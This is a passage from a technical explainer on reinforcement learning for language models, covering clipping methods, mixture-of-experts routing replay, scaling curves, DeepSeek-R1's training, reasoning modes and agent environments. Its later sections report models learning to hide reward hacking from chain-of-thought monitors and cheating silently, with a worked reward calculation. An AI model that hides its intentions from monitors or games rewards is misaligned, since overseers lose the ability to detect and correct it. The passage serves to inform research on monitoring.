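MiniMax found a different problem with clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning, were rare in MiniMax's base model. Their ratios therefore rose quickly, and GRPO clipped them after the first update. Because MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates from each batch, these tokens contributed nothing to most of the updates. Raising the clipping limit, as the DAPO team had done, did not help enough.

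MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the ratio but never drops the token:

J(θ) = E[ (1/Σᵢ|yᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ w(rᵢ,ₜ) Aᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | x, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ]

where w(r) is the smaller of r and a cap, which the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose "Wait" appears in a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73, and its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02. Its ratio is 2, so with a limit of 1.28 GRPO no longer raises it. With a cap of 1.28, CISPO still does, with a weight of 1.28 × 1.73 = 2.21.

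In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps. The full reinforcement learning run for MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model with 456 billion parameters, took three weeks on 512 chips and cost about $534,700 in rental fees.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues object that CISPO never stops adjusting a token's probability, and their runs collapsed early when they removed clipping and made several updates per batch. But Khatri and colleagues used CISPO in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours without instability, and found it less sensitive than DAPO's loss to the choice of clipping limit. Numerical precision may explain the difference, since Khatri and colleagues used a 32-bit output layer, while Zheng, Lin and colleagues deliberately made the mismatch between training and inference large.

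### Why mixture-of-experts models are more fragile

Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO both came from organizations that train large mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small router sends each token to only a few of the many sub-networks, or experts, in a layer, so a huge model needs less computation to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model of this kind with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for any token. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active, and its router sends each token to 8 of 512 experts.

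The router's choice turns tiny errors into large ones. If two experts score 2.0001 and 2.0000 and only one can be chosen, a rounding difference can swap them, and a different sub-network then processes the token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the routers chose different experts in the training and inference engines, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that updates also change the router's choices, with about 10% of the experts for a given response changing after each update.

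In Ma and colleagues' version of routing replay, the inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. The training engine still computes how much weight each expert gets, so the router continues to learn. Replay halved the divergence, to 0.00075, and added 3.45% to the time per token. The table compares GRPO with and without routing replay.

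| Training of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Collapse without replay | Best score without replay | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, tuned model, 8 updates per batch | Step 120 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Math, tuned model, 1 update per batch | Step 60 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Math, base model, 1 update per batch | Step 105 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Software engineering | Step 90 | 31.8 | 38.6 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed, though the math runs lasted only 180 steps. Before the failure at step 60, the logs showed the two engines' probabilities differing by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%.

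Zheng, Liu and colleagues had said that GSPO makes replay unnecessary. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GSPO stayed stable without replay and scored 66.8, but adding replay raised the score to 69.0.

A drawback of replay is that it trains the model with experts its current router might not choose. In their longer experiments, Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that Ma and colleagues' version brought no gain with one update per batch. With two updates, it did worse than an older version that records the experts in the training engine. With four or eight, it did better, and the older version could not keep training stable. *PR2* (2026) explains that recorded choices go out of date as the router learns, and proposes predicting how the router will change.

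### Recovering from a collapse

Going back to an earlier checkpoint often fails to rescue a collapsed run. Zheng, Liu and colleagues could not recover collapsed GRPO runs this way, even with new settings and new problems to train on. Microsoft AI found that the weights could already be faulty long before the collapse.

Microsoft instead returns to the model from before reinforcement learning, fine-tunes it with supervised learning on about a million successful rollouts from the failed run, and then resumes reinforcement learning. The new model keeps most of the learned skill but not the damaged weights. Rollouts from several late checkpoints worked better than those from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Microsoft needed this procedure less often as it fixed the numerical problems.

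### How gains grow with compute

Once a run is stable, a team has to decide how long to continue it. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on math. They fitted the success rate R on 1,000 held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In their longest run, B was 1.7. The formula then gives 50% of the gain at C_mid, 76% at twice that compute, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times.

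That run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half predicted that the success rate would level off at 0.645, and the actual rate leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the curve usually fitted in pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Khatri and colleagues then compared training choices by their fitted curves.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| 32-bit output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
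| CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO's loss | Higher ceiling |
| Leaving out silent groups | Higher ceiling |
| Retiring problems with a success rate of 90% or more | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches or longer rollouts | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| PipelineRL | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, or not | Little difference |
| 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, same total | Little difference |

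Some of these effects on the ceiling shrank in a second test. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, then reversed each choice in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Returning to DAPO's loss, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. The first tests had started from a recipe that became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so the low ceilings in those tests may partly reflect runs that were starting to fail. The 32-bit output layer still helped when the team repeated the second test on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

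When training is stable, the starting point may also matter less. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tuned one base model on answers from three teacher models, then put each version through the same long reinforcement learning run. All three ended with similar math scores.

Microsoft AI instead reports that each doubling of compute raised scores by about the same amount over thousands of steps. This is compatible with the S-shaped curve, whose middle is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Microsoft also switched to newer base models during its math and science training and raised the length limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Khatri and colleagues' formula assumes a fixed model and fixed data, and changes like Microsoft's can raise the score at which the curve levels off during training.

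*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both shapes to the same runs, and both matched very well because the plateau appears only late in training. Forecasts for math were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning varied more.

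## Training long written reasoning

Eight months after DeepSeek-R1's release, *Nature* published the fullest account of its training, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). Its supplement, also titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds data counts and costs. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the engineer Lewis Tunstall told Gibney (2025) that R1 had "kick-started a revolution", as other researchers tried to extend its methods beyond math and coding.

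### R1-Zero: no example answers

DeepSeek trained two models from one base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning first. People's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so DeepSeek suspected that copying them might keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

The prompt described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks before answering, with tags for the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek deliberately kept the prompt minimal so that any habit, such as checking an answer, would have to come from the base model or from training.

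The reward gave equal weight to a verifier's score for accuracy and a format check for the reasoning tags. DeepSeek used no reward model because it had seen policies exploit such models in large runs. It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, so the KL penalty slowed the policy's drift without limiting how far it could go.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one. The average human contestant scores 37.8%. Accuracy on the easier MATH benchmark problems quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

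The responses also grew, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "verify", "mistake" and "however", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after 8,000.

*DeepSeek-R1* goes too far in attributing the longer thinking solely to the model's own adaptation. At update 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped then. The count of reflective words appears to be a raw total, so longer responses would raise it even if reflection was no more common per token. DeepSeek also notes that PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, which discourages long responses, while GRPO puts the KL term in the loss. Part of the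 growth in length may therefore not reflect better reasoning, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

R1-Zero's base model had probably been trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began, since its training data included a lot of math and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero was a poor product, with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek suspects that the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage it, since a correct answer earned the same score in any mixture of languages. The model also followed instructions badly and was little help with tasks such as writing.

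### R1: four stages of repair

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and began with a small set of cold-start examples, which give reinforcement learning a better starting point. For each of thousands of problems, it sampled several solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also used its DeepSeek-V3 model to translate any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question.

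Tuning on these examples produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on AIME. DeepSeek describes this as a partial loss of reasoning and attributes it to the small number of examples. But this model, like R1-Zero, started from the base model, which scored 15.6%, so 59.0% is a large gain for a few thousand examples.

DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which restored most of the lost math ability. To stop the language mixing from returning, it added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. DeepSeek also set GRPO's clip range to 10, far above the usual 0.2, so a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. It found that lower values cut off the gradient for too many tokens.

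DeepSeek then ran a second round of instruction tuning, again starting from the base model, to add skills outside math and competitive coding. It sampled solutions from the model it had just trained, kept the correct ones, and discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. It later used the same data to train smaller models.

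The last stage was 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning. Verifiers scored reasoning tasks, and reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the general data and the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 updates, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

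| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | Second tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
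| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The repairs lowered some scores. R1-Zero beats the final R1 on GPQA Diamond and on China's national math olympiad, where it scores 88.1 to R1's 78.8.

Some of the final jump in chat scores may come from R1 learning to write answers that language-model judges rate highly. The chat benchmarks Arena-Hard, on which R1 gained 17 points, and AlpacaEval both use such judges. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek also had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. This can't explain the whole improvement, because R1 shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking based on blind votes by users.

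### What the training used

The *Nature* supplement gives the size of each dataset.

| Subject | Reinforcement learning prompts | Examples in second tuning | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 26,000 | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 22,000 | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 66,000 | 177,812 | 1,420 |

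The 804,745 tuning examples average 5,355 tokens each. They total about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used for pretraining.

DeepSeek's figures for the size of R1-Zero's training set don't match. R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of 208,000 questions, but the table has only 88,000 reasoning prompts. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set, but none is listed in the supplement.

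At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the *Nature* supplement puts the cost at $294,000:

- R1-Zero: 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000
- creating the tuning data: 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000
- R1: 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000

The total cost of training R1 rightly includes the cost of R1-Zero, because R1-Zero's solutions became the cold-start examples. The total excludes the earlier experiments on a smaller model and the base model, whose 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost $5.6 million at the same hourly price. It is therefore the cost of repeating the run with a known recipe and an existing base model.

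### Several levels of effort in one model

R1 reasons at greater length on harder problems, but it has no setting for reasoning effort. Alibaba added a simple one to Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the method Thinking Mode Fusion. Alibaba took a model that had already learned to reason and tuned it on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. Examples with reasoning had the flag "/think" in the prompt, and the others had "/no_think" and an empty reasoning block. Some reasoning examples had no flag, so the model learned to reason by default.

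Only the two flagship models went through this training. The smaller models learned both modes from the flagships' outputs and token probabilities, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). To turn reasoning off, the software writes the empty reasoning block itself, and the model continues from there.

Qwen3 can also answer from unfinished reasoning, although Alibaba did not train it to do so. The software stops the reasoning partway and inserts a sentence stating that it is time to answer. A user can therefore limit the reasoning to a set number of tokens.

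A token limit imposed from outside can cut reasoning off at a bad moment. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested a later model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, on 216 episodes in which a team had to share information and then take the right actions on a bomb. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with reasoning off, 30.6% with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no reasoning, capped reasoning reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 but raised wrong actions from 97 to 109. Among teams that did not run out of time, success rose only from 31% to 38%. Without a cap it was at least 78%, although 51 teams never acted.

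DeepSeek-V4 instead learned its levels of effort in training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them with reinforcement learning, giving each mode its own length penalty and context window (the most text the model can handle at once). Think Max had a weaker penalty and a longer window, and its system prompt has an extra instruction to break the problem down thoroughly and write out every step and rejected idea. DeepSeek then combined the specialists into one model. DeepSeek does not publish the sizes of the penalties.

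| Benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition math) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard math) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 |

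Most of the benefit comes from turning reasoning on. Think Max raises scores a lot on Apex and factual recall, slightly lowers the score on MCPAtlas, and adds little on the other benchmarks. Reasoning helps less with fixing software, perhaps because an agent can work through a problem over many tool calls even without a separate chain of thought. On the math, science and factual benchmarks, DeepSeek also gave the modes different token limits (8,000, 128,000 and 384,000), so those results don't isolate the effect of training.

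More reasoning can make up for a smaller model on some tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about a sixth as many parameters as V4-Pro, but in Think Max mode it scores 94.8 on HMMT, compared with 94.0 for V4-Pro in Think High. On SimpleQA-Verified it scores only 34.1 to V4-Pro's 46.2, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored.

The prompt text that selects a reasoning mode can itself affect accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested open models that read images and video, and compared switching reasoning off with leaving it on but supplying an empty thought. The model writes no reasoning in either case, but the empty thought lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 6.4 points for several models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. The prompts differed only in details such as a line setting the reasoning effort. A team that compares effort levels should therefore use the exact format from training.

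### Overlong reasoning and length penalties

R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions, as Guo, Yang and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek had tried to prevent this by having DeepSeek-V3 write brief reasoning for sums such as 1 + 2 and by leaving reasoning out of its example replies to greetings.

JetBrains found that two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens on a noticeable share of prompts, and so scored near zero unless their reasoning was capped. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs. This is plausible because a rollout that never reaches an answer earns no reward, so reinforcement learning directly discourages it. A student model that mostly copies finished solutions seldom practices getting out of a loop.

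Subtracting a penalty from the reward for long responses is the obvious remedy, but too large a penalty can make the model less accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and that long reasoning solves a hard problem 40% of the time and short reasoning 30%. With a penalty of 0.15 for long responses, the expected reward is 0.25 for long reasoning and 0.30 for short, so training moves the model toward the less accurate method. A penalty of 0.05 would preserve long reasoning on this problem and still shorten responses to an easy one on which long reasoning raises success only from 95% to 96%.

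GRPO can amplify a small length penalty because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts of a problem are wrong. Four are short and score 0, and four are long and score −0.02. The mean is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the short failures get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same as right and wrong answers get in a group split evenly between them. Training therefore pushes the model toward short answers on the problems that need longer reasoning. Penalizing length only in correct rollouts avoids this, because a group of failures then produces no update. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also helps, since the advantages shrink to ±0.01.

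A team can even penalize length by accident. When a chip fails or another job takes over the chip, the simplest fix is to restart unfinished responses from scratch. Short responses are more likely to finish before the next interruption, so they are overrepresented among the finished ones. Suppose a model writes responses of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens equally often, and every 1,000 tokens carries a 10% chance of interruption. A short response finishes without interruption 90% of the time and a long one 35%, so 72% of the finished responses are short. DeepSeek-V4's software avoids the problem by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming from the last one saved.

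### Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself

Developers disagree about whether training should judge the chain of thought or only the answer. DeepSeek applied the language-consistency reward directly to R1's chain of thought, used the safety reward model to evaluate it along with the answer, and shaped its style through filtering and rewriting.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language-consistency reward kept the share of words in the right language stable, while without it the share drifted down. Math scores hardly changed with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer reasoning they can read.

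By contrast, OpenAI put no direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought in its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to their model card, because earlier research had found that models penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning. As a result, the reasoning can contain invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so the company advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

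OpenAI's earlier *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that a second model caught reward hacking in coding tasks far better when it could read the reasoning of o3-mini and similar agents than when it saw only their actions and outputs. Even the weaker GPT-4o could do this. The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward. This produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light optimization, but under heavier optimization the agents learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and went on cheating.

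A simple calculation shows why. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and the monitor subtracts 1 point when the model writes about cheating. The expected reward is then 0.3 for honest work, 0 for open cheating and 1 for silent cheating. The penalty makes honest work better than open cheating, but silent cheating still earns the most. If the model never happens to cheat silently, training can't reinforce it and the penalty works as intended, but silent cheating is likely to occur with enough training.

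Google ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

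If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first one. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

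A reward for the answer alone still changes how the model reasons, because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If dishonest reasoning tends to come before answers that score badly, training will make it rarer. Unlike a reward that also judges the reasoning, an answer-only reward doesn't favor hiding a thought when the answer stays the same.

R1's language-consistency reward lies somewhere in between. It gives the model no reason to conceal a plan, since an honest description in English earns the same reward as a dishonest one. The safety reward is riskier, because it can lower a response's score for dangerous reasoning even when the final answer properly refuses. DeepSeek reports no test of whether this reward taught R1 to hide anything.

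### How far to trust the text

A chain of thought is text that a model learned to write because it tended to precede high-scoring answers. The training doesn't require this text to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. R1's reasoning often sounds like a person thinking aloud, with frequent use of "I" and "wait". DeepSeek says this vivid style mostly reflects the company's design choices and warns that it could lead users to trust the model too much.

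Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model on a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A clean chain of thought is less reassuring when a model has this ability, though having it doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

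Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. If 10% of a model's solutions were hacks and honest solutions never mentioned hacking, Google's figures imply that a solution whose reasoning didn't mention hacking would have had about a 1.2% chance of being a hack at the start of the run and 3.9% by the end. The accident made the evidence about three times weaker, but 3.9% is still well below the 10% a reader would assume without looking at the reasoning. An admission of cheating is stronger evidence than silence, because a model is unlikely to admit to cheating it didn't do.

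A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves 31.7% of the HMMT problems without a chain of thought and 94.0% in Think High, so it probably needs the written steps for most of these problems. A model can't easily hide steps that it has to write down to use. But returning a stored test answer takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do that without writing anything about it. Monitors that read the reasoning are therefore better suited to catching long, complicated plans than simple cheats, for which inspecting the code and actions makes more sense.

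Anyone can test whether an open-weight model's answer depends on its written steps. In the earlier example, the model calculates 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68. Someone can change 340 to 350 and let the model continue. An answer of 418 would show that the model used the written number. If it still answers 408 without mentioning the error, it may have worked out the product some other way.

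## Training tool calls in simulated environments

A model writing a chain of thought can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context. Tool calls add new information, such as the output of a test, and let the model act on other software. An agent is a model that makes such calls repeatedly to finish a task. An agent program, also called a harness or scaffold, passes the calls to the tools and returns the results. To train an agent with reinforcement learning, a team needs an environment for every rollout, with a task, tools that respond and a rule for scoring the outcome.

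### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a greeting to a program. The agent software first describes each tool in the prompt, giving its name, purpose and parameter types. One tool, `write_file`, might take two strings, a path and some text, and a true-or-false setting for replacing an existing file.

The model reasons about the request and then writes a tool call. *DeepSeek-V4* introduces a format in which a call consists of XML-style tags, with a special token that sets them apart from ordinary text. One tag names the tool, and each parameter has its own tag that gives its name, its value and a flag showing whether the value is a string. The model writes strings as they are and other values, such as numbers and lists, in JSON. The agent program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reasons about the result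 and either makes another call or answers the user.

DeepSeek chose this format to reduce escaping errors. In JSON, a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash in front of it, and every backslash needs a second one. To write the line `print("Hi\n")` to a file, a model that puts the whole call in JSON has to produce `print(\"Hi\\n\")`. If it leaves out the backslash before a quotation mark, the string ends early and the software can't read the call. If it doesn't double the backslash before the n, the call works, but the file gets a line break in the middle of the string and the program fails. At 99.9% accuracy per escape, an edit with 200 escapes has no escaping errors only 82% of the time.

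With the new format, the model copies the line unchanged. DeepSeek reports fewer escaping failures and tool-call errors in its experiments but gives no error rates.

### Why training ignores the tool's text

The tokens that a tool returns stay in the context, but the training program masks them, as instruction tuning masks the prompt. This follows from the policy gradient. Suppose a rollout alternates between the model's text a₁, a₂, … and tool results o₁, o₂, …, and hₖ is everything before the k-th step. The probability of the rollout is

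P(rollout) = Πₖ π_θ(aₖ | hₖ) × Πₖ P_env(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

where P_env is the probability that the environment returns a given result. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. P_env doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its gradient is zero, which leaves

∇log P(rollout) = Σₖ ∇log π_θ(aₖ | hₖ)

Only the model's own tokens remain.

Without the mask, a rollout with 300 tokens from the model and 2,000 tokens of file contents would get 87% of its loss terms from text the model didn't write. Training on a successful rollout would make the model more likely to generate that text, and it might start inventing tool results instead of waiting for them. Supervised tuning on recorded tool use needs the same mask. If the loss is divided by length, that length should also count only the model's tokens. Otherwise, each of the 300 tokens would get a weight of 1/2,300 instead of 1/300.

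Developers can also mask the model's mistakes in supervised data. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan. For its first round of tool-use examples, Meituan kept only attempts that reached the correct final state. It masked failed calls and badly formatted turns in those attempts but left them in the context, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. This eases a weakness of behavior cloning, which is that recordings seldom show recovery.

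### One reward for many calls

Most agent training gives a single reward at the end of the task. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a project on open training data for agents, gives 1 if the final tests come out as expected and 0 otherwise. Meituan also relies mainly on the outcome and trains with GSPO.

Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, a successful rollout also reinforces useless calls and errors the agent later fixed. Only comparing many rollouts can separate useful steps from useless ones. If an agent runs the tests before submitting in half its rollouts, and this raises its success rate from 30% to 40%, it takes about 360 rollouts for that difference to be twice its standard error.

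Rewarding each step would give faster feedback, but a model could easily exploit it. If finishing the task added 1 to the reward and every successful call added 0.05, the model could get the same reward by reading 20 irrelevant files.

Agents also succeed less often on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the figures are 36% and 0.6%. At a success rate of 0.6%, about 95% of groups of eight rollouts contain no successes and so give no training signal. Meituan therefore starts with easier tasks and basic skills, then moves to harder combinations. It also assigns more rollouts to tasks with low success rates. It reports that gradually increasing the difficulty helped most on the hardest problems.

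### Simulated tools and users

Real services are poorly suited to training agents because they cost money, contain private data and change over time, and an agent in training could do damage. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot built a simulated environment instead. The company collected over 3,000 real tools from GitHub that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. It also generated over 20,000 synthetic tools, starting from broad categories such as financial trading and robot control and working down to specific applications.

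Moonshot then created thousands of agents by combining different system prompts with different sets of tools. Each agent got tasks, and every task had its own rubric. Language models with invented personalities played the users, and a simulator stood in for the tools. The simulator kept track of earlier actions, so a meeting added to a calendar would still be there later, and it sometimes returned partial failures. A judging model checked every attempt against the rubric and kept only the successful ones. This produced tens of thousands of examples for instruction tuning.

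Moonshot says the data significantly improved tool use, but gives no scores for a model trained without that data. The finished model scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service with simulated users, but that score also reflects later reinforcement learning.

A simulator can contradict itself, for example by quoting one price for a flight and charging another. Moonshot acknowledges this limit and runs the agent's code in real sandboxes, which are isolated computers, for programming tasks. *SynthTools* (2025) tests whether a language model can imitate each tool reliably and drops the tools that fail. Its public dataset has 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments, with 79,925 tasks. Training Qwen3 models on it improved scores on several benchmarks, including some that use real services, so skills learned with simulated tools can transfer to real ones.

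### Environments built as working programs

Other developers use language models to write the tools as real code with a database behind them. The code determines the results, and a program can check the final state of the database. *EnvFactory* (2026) builds environments this way. It criticizes simulators as prone to hallucination and reports better results than earlier methods with far fewer environments.

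*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes 1,827 such environments, all built by an agent. The agent creates a database and a set of tools, then writes tasks and a solution for each. The solution may call the tools and perform logical steps, but it may not read the database directly. Otherwise, a task could be impossible to solve with the tools alone. A solution could find the cheapest hotel by querying the database, for example, even if none of the tools returned prices. For software engineering, DeepSeek searched millions of pairs of bug reports and code changes on GitHub and had another agent set up working copies of the software.

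Meituan's pipeline starts from a description of a domain and generates tools, a database and code, which a debugging agent and unit tests then check. Over 95% of the designs became working tools. The pipeline covers more than 20 domains, each with over 60 tools and a map of which tools depend on which. To make a task, it picks a chain of tools, fills the database with the records they need, and writes a request that the chain can fulfill. It then adds other tools so that the agent being trained has to choose from at least 20 in each environment.

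Meituan adds a tool only when the database already contains everything the tool depends on, because adding tools at random would break some tasks. For example, a tool that cancels bookings needs a booking, which needs a customer and a hotel. If one of those records is missing, a correct solution fails and training penalizes it.

Meituan built tens of thousands of environments and DeepSeek built 1,827, but they count environments differently. Each of Meituan's environments defines one task, while those in *SynthTools* average about 12 tasks.

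### Deliberate noise

Real users are vague, and real tools time out or return incomplete data. Meituan added both kinds of noise during reinforcement learning, starting mildly and adding more as the model improved. It kept every task solvable so that good work would not be penalized. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* compares training with and without the noise on two tests of tool use, with scores averaged over four attempts.

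| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Tau2-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| Tau2-Bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training without noise raised the score on the ordinary Tau2-Bench by 8.3 points, but on the noisy version by only 3.4. Adding noise to the training narrowed that gap without lowering ordinary scores, though the best model still lost 21 points on Tau2-Bench when Meituan added noise to the test. The noisy tests probably contain the same kinds of noise as the training, so the gain from training with noise may be smaller with real users.

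### Fifty million sandboxes

Every rollout needs its own copy of the environment, or one agent's changes would affect another's task. Meituan ran up to 32,000 environments at once on about 400 machines. DeepSeek-V4's platform can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in one cluster.

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report from July, describes agent training on contexts of up to a million tokens. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, training and evaluation used 51,219,741 sandboxes. Moonshot created them from 1,505,678 images (saved copies of a computer's files and software), an average of 34 sandboxes per image.

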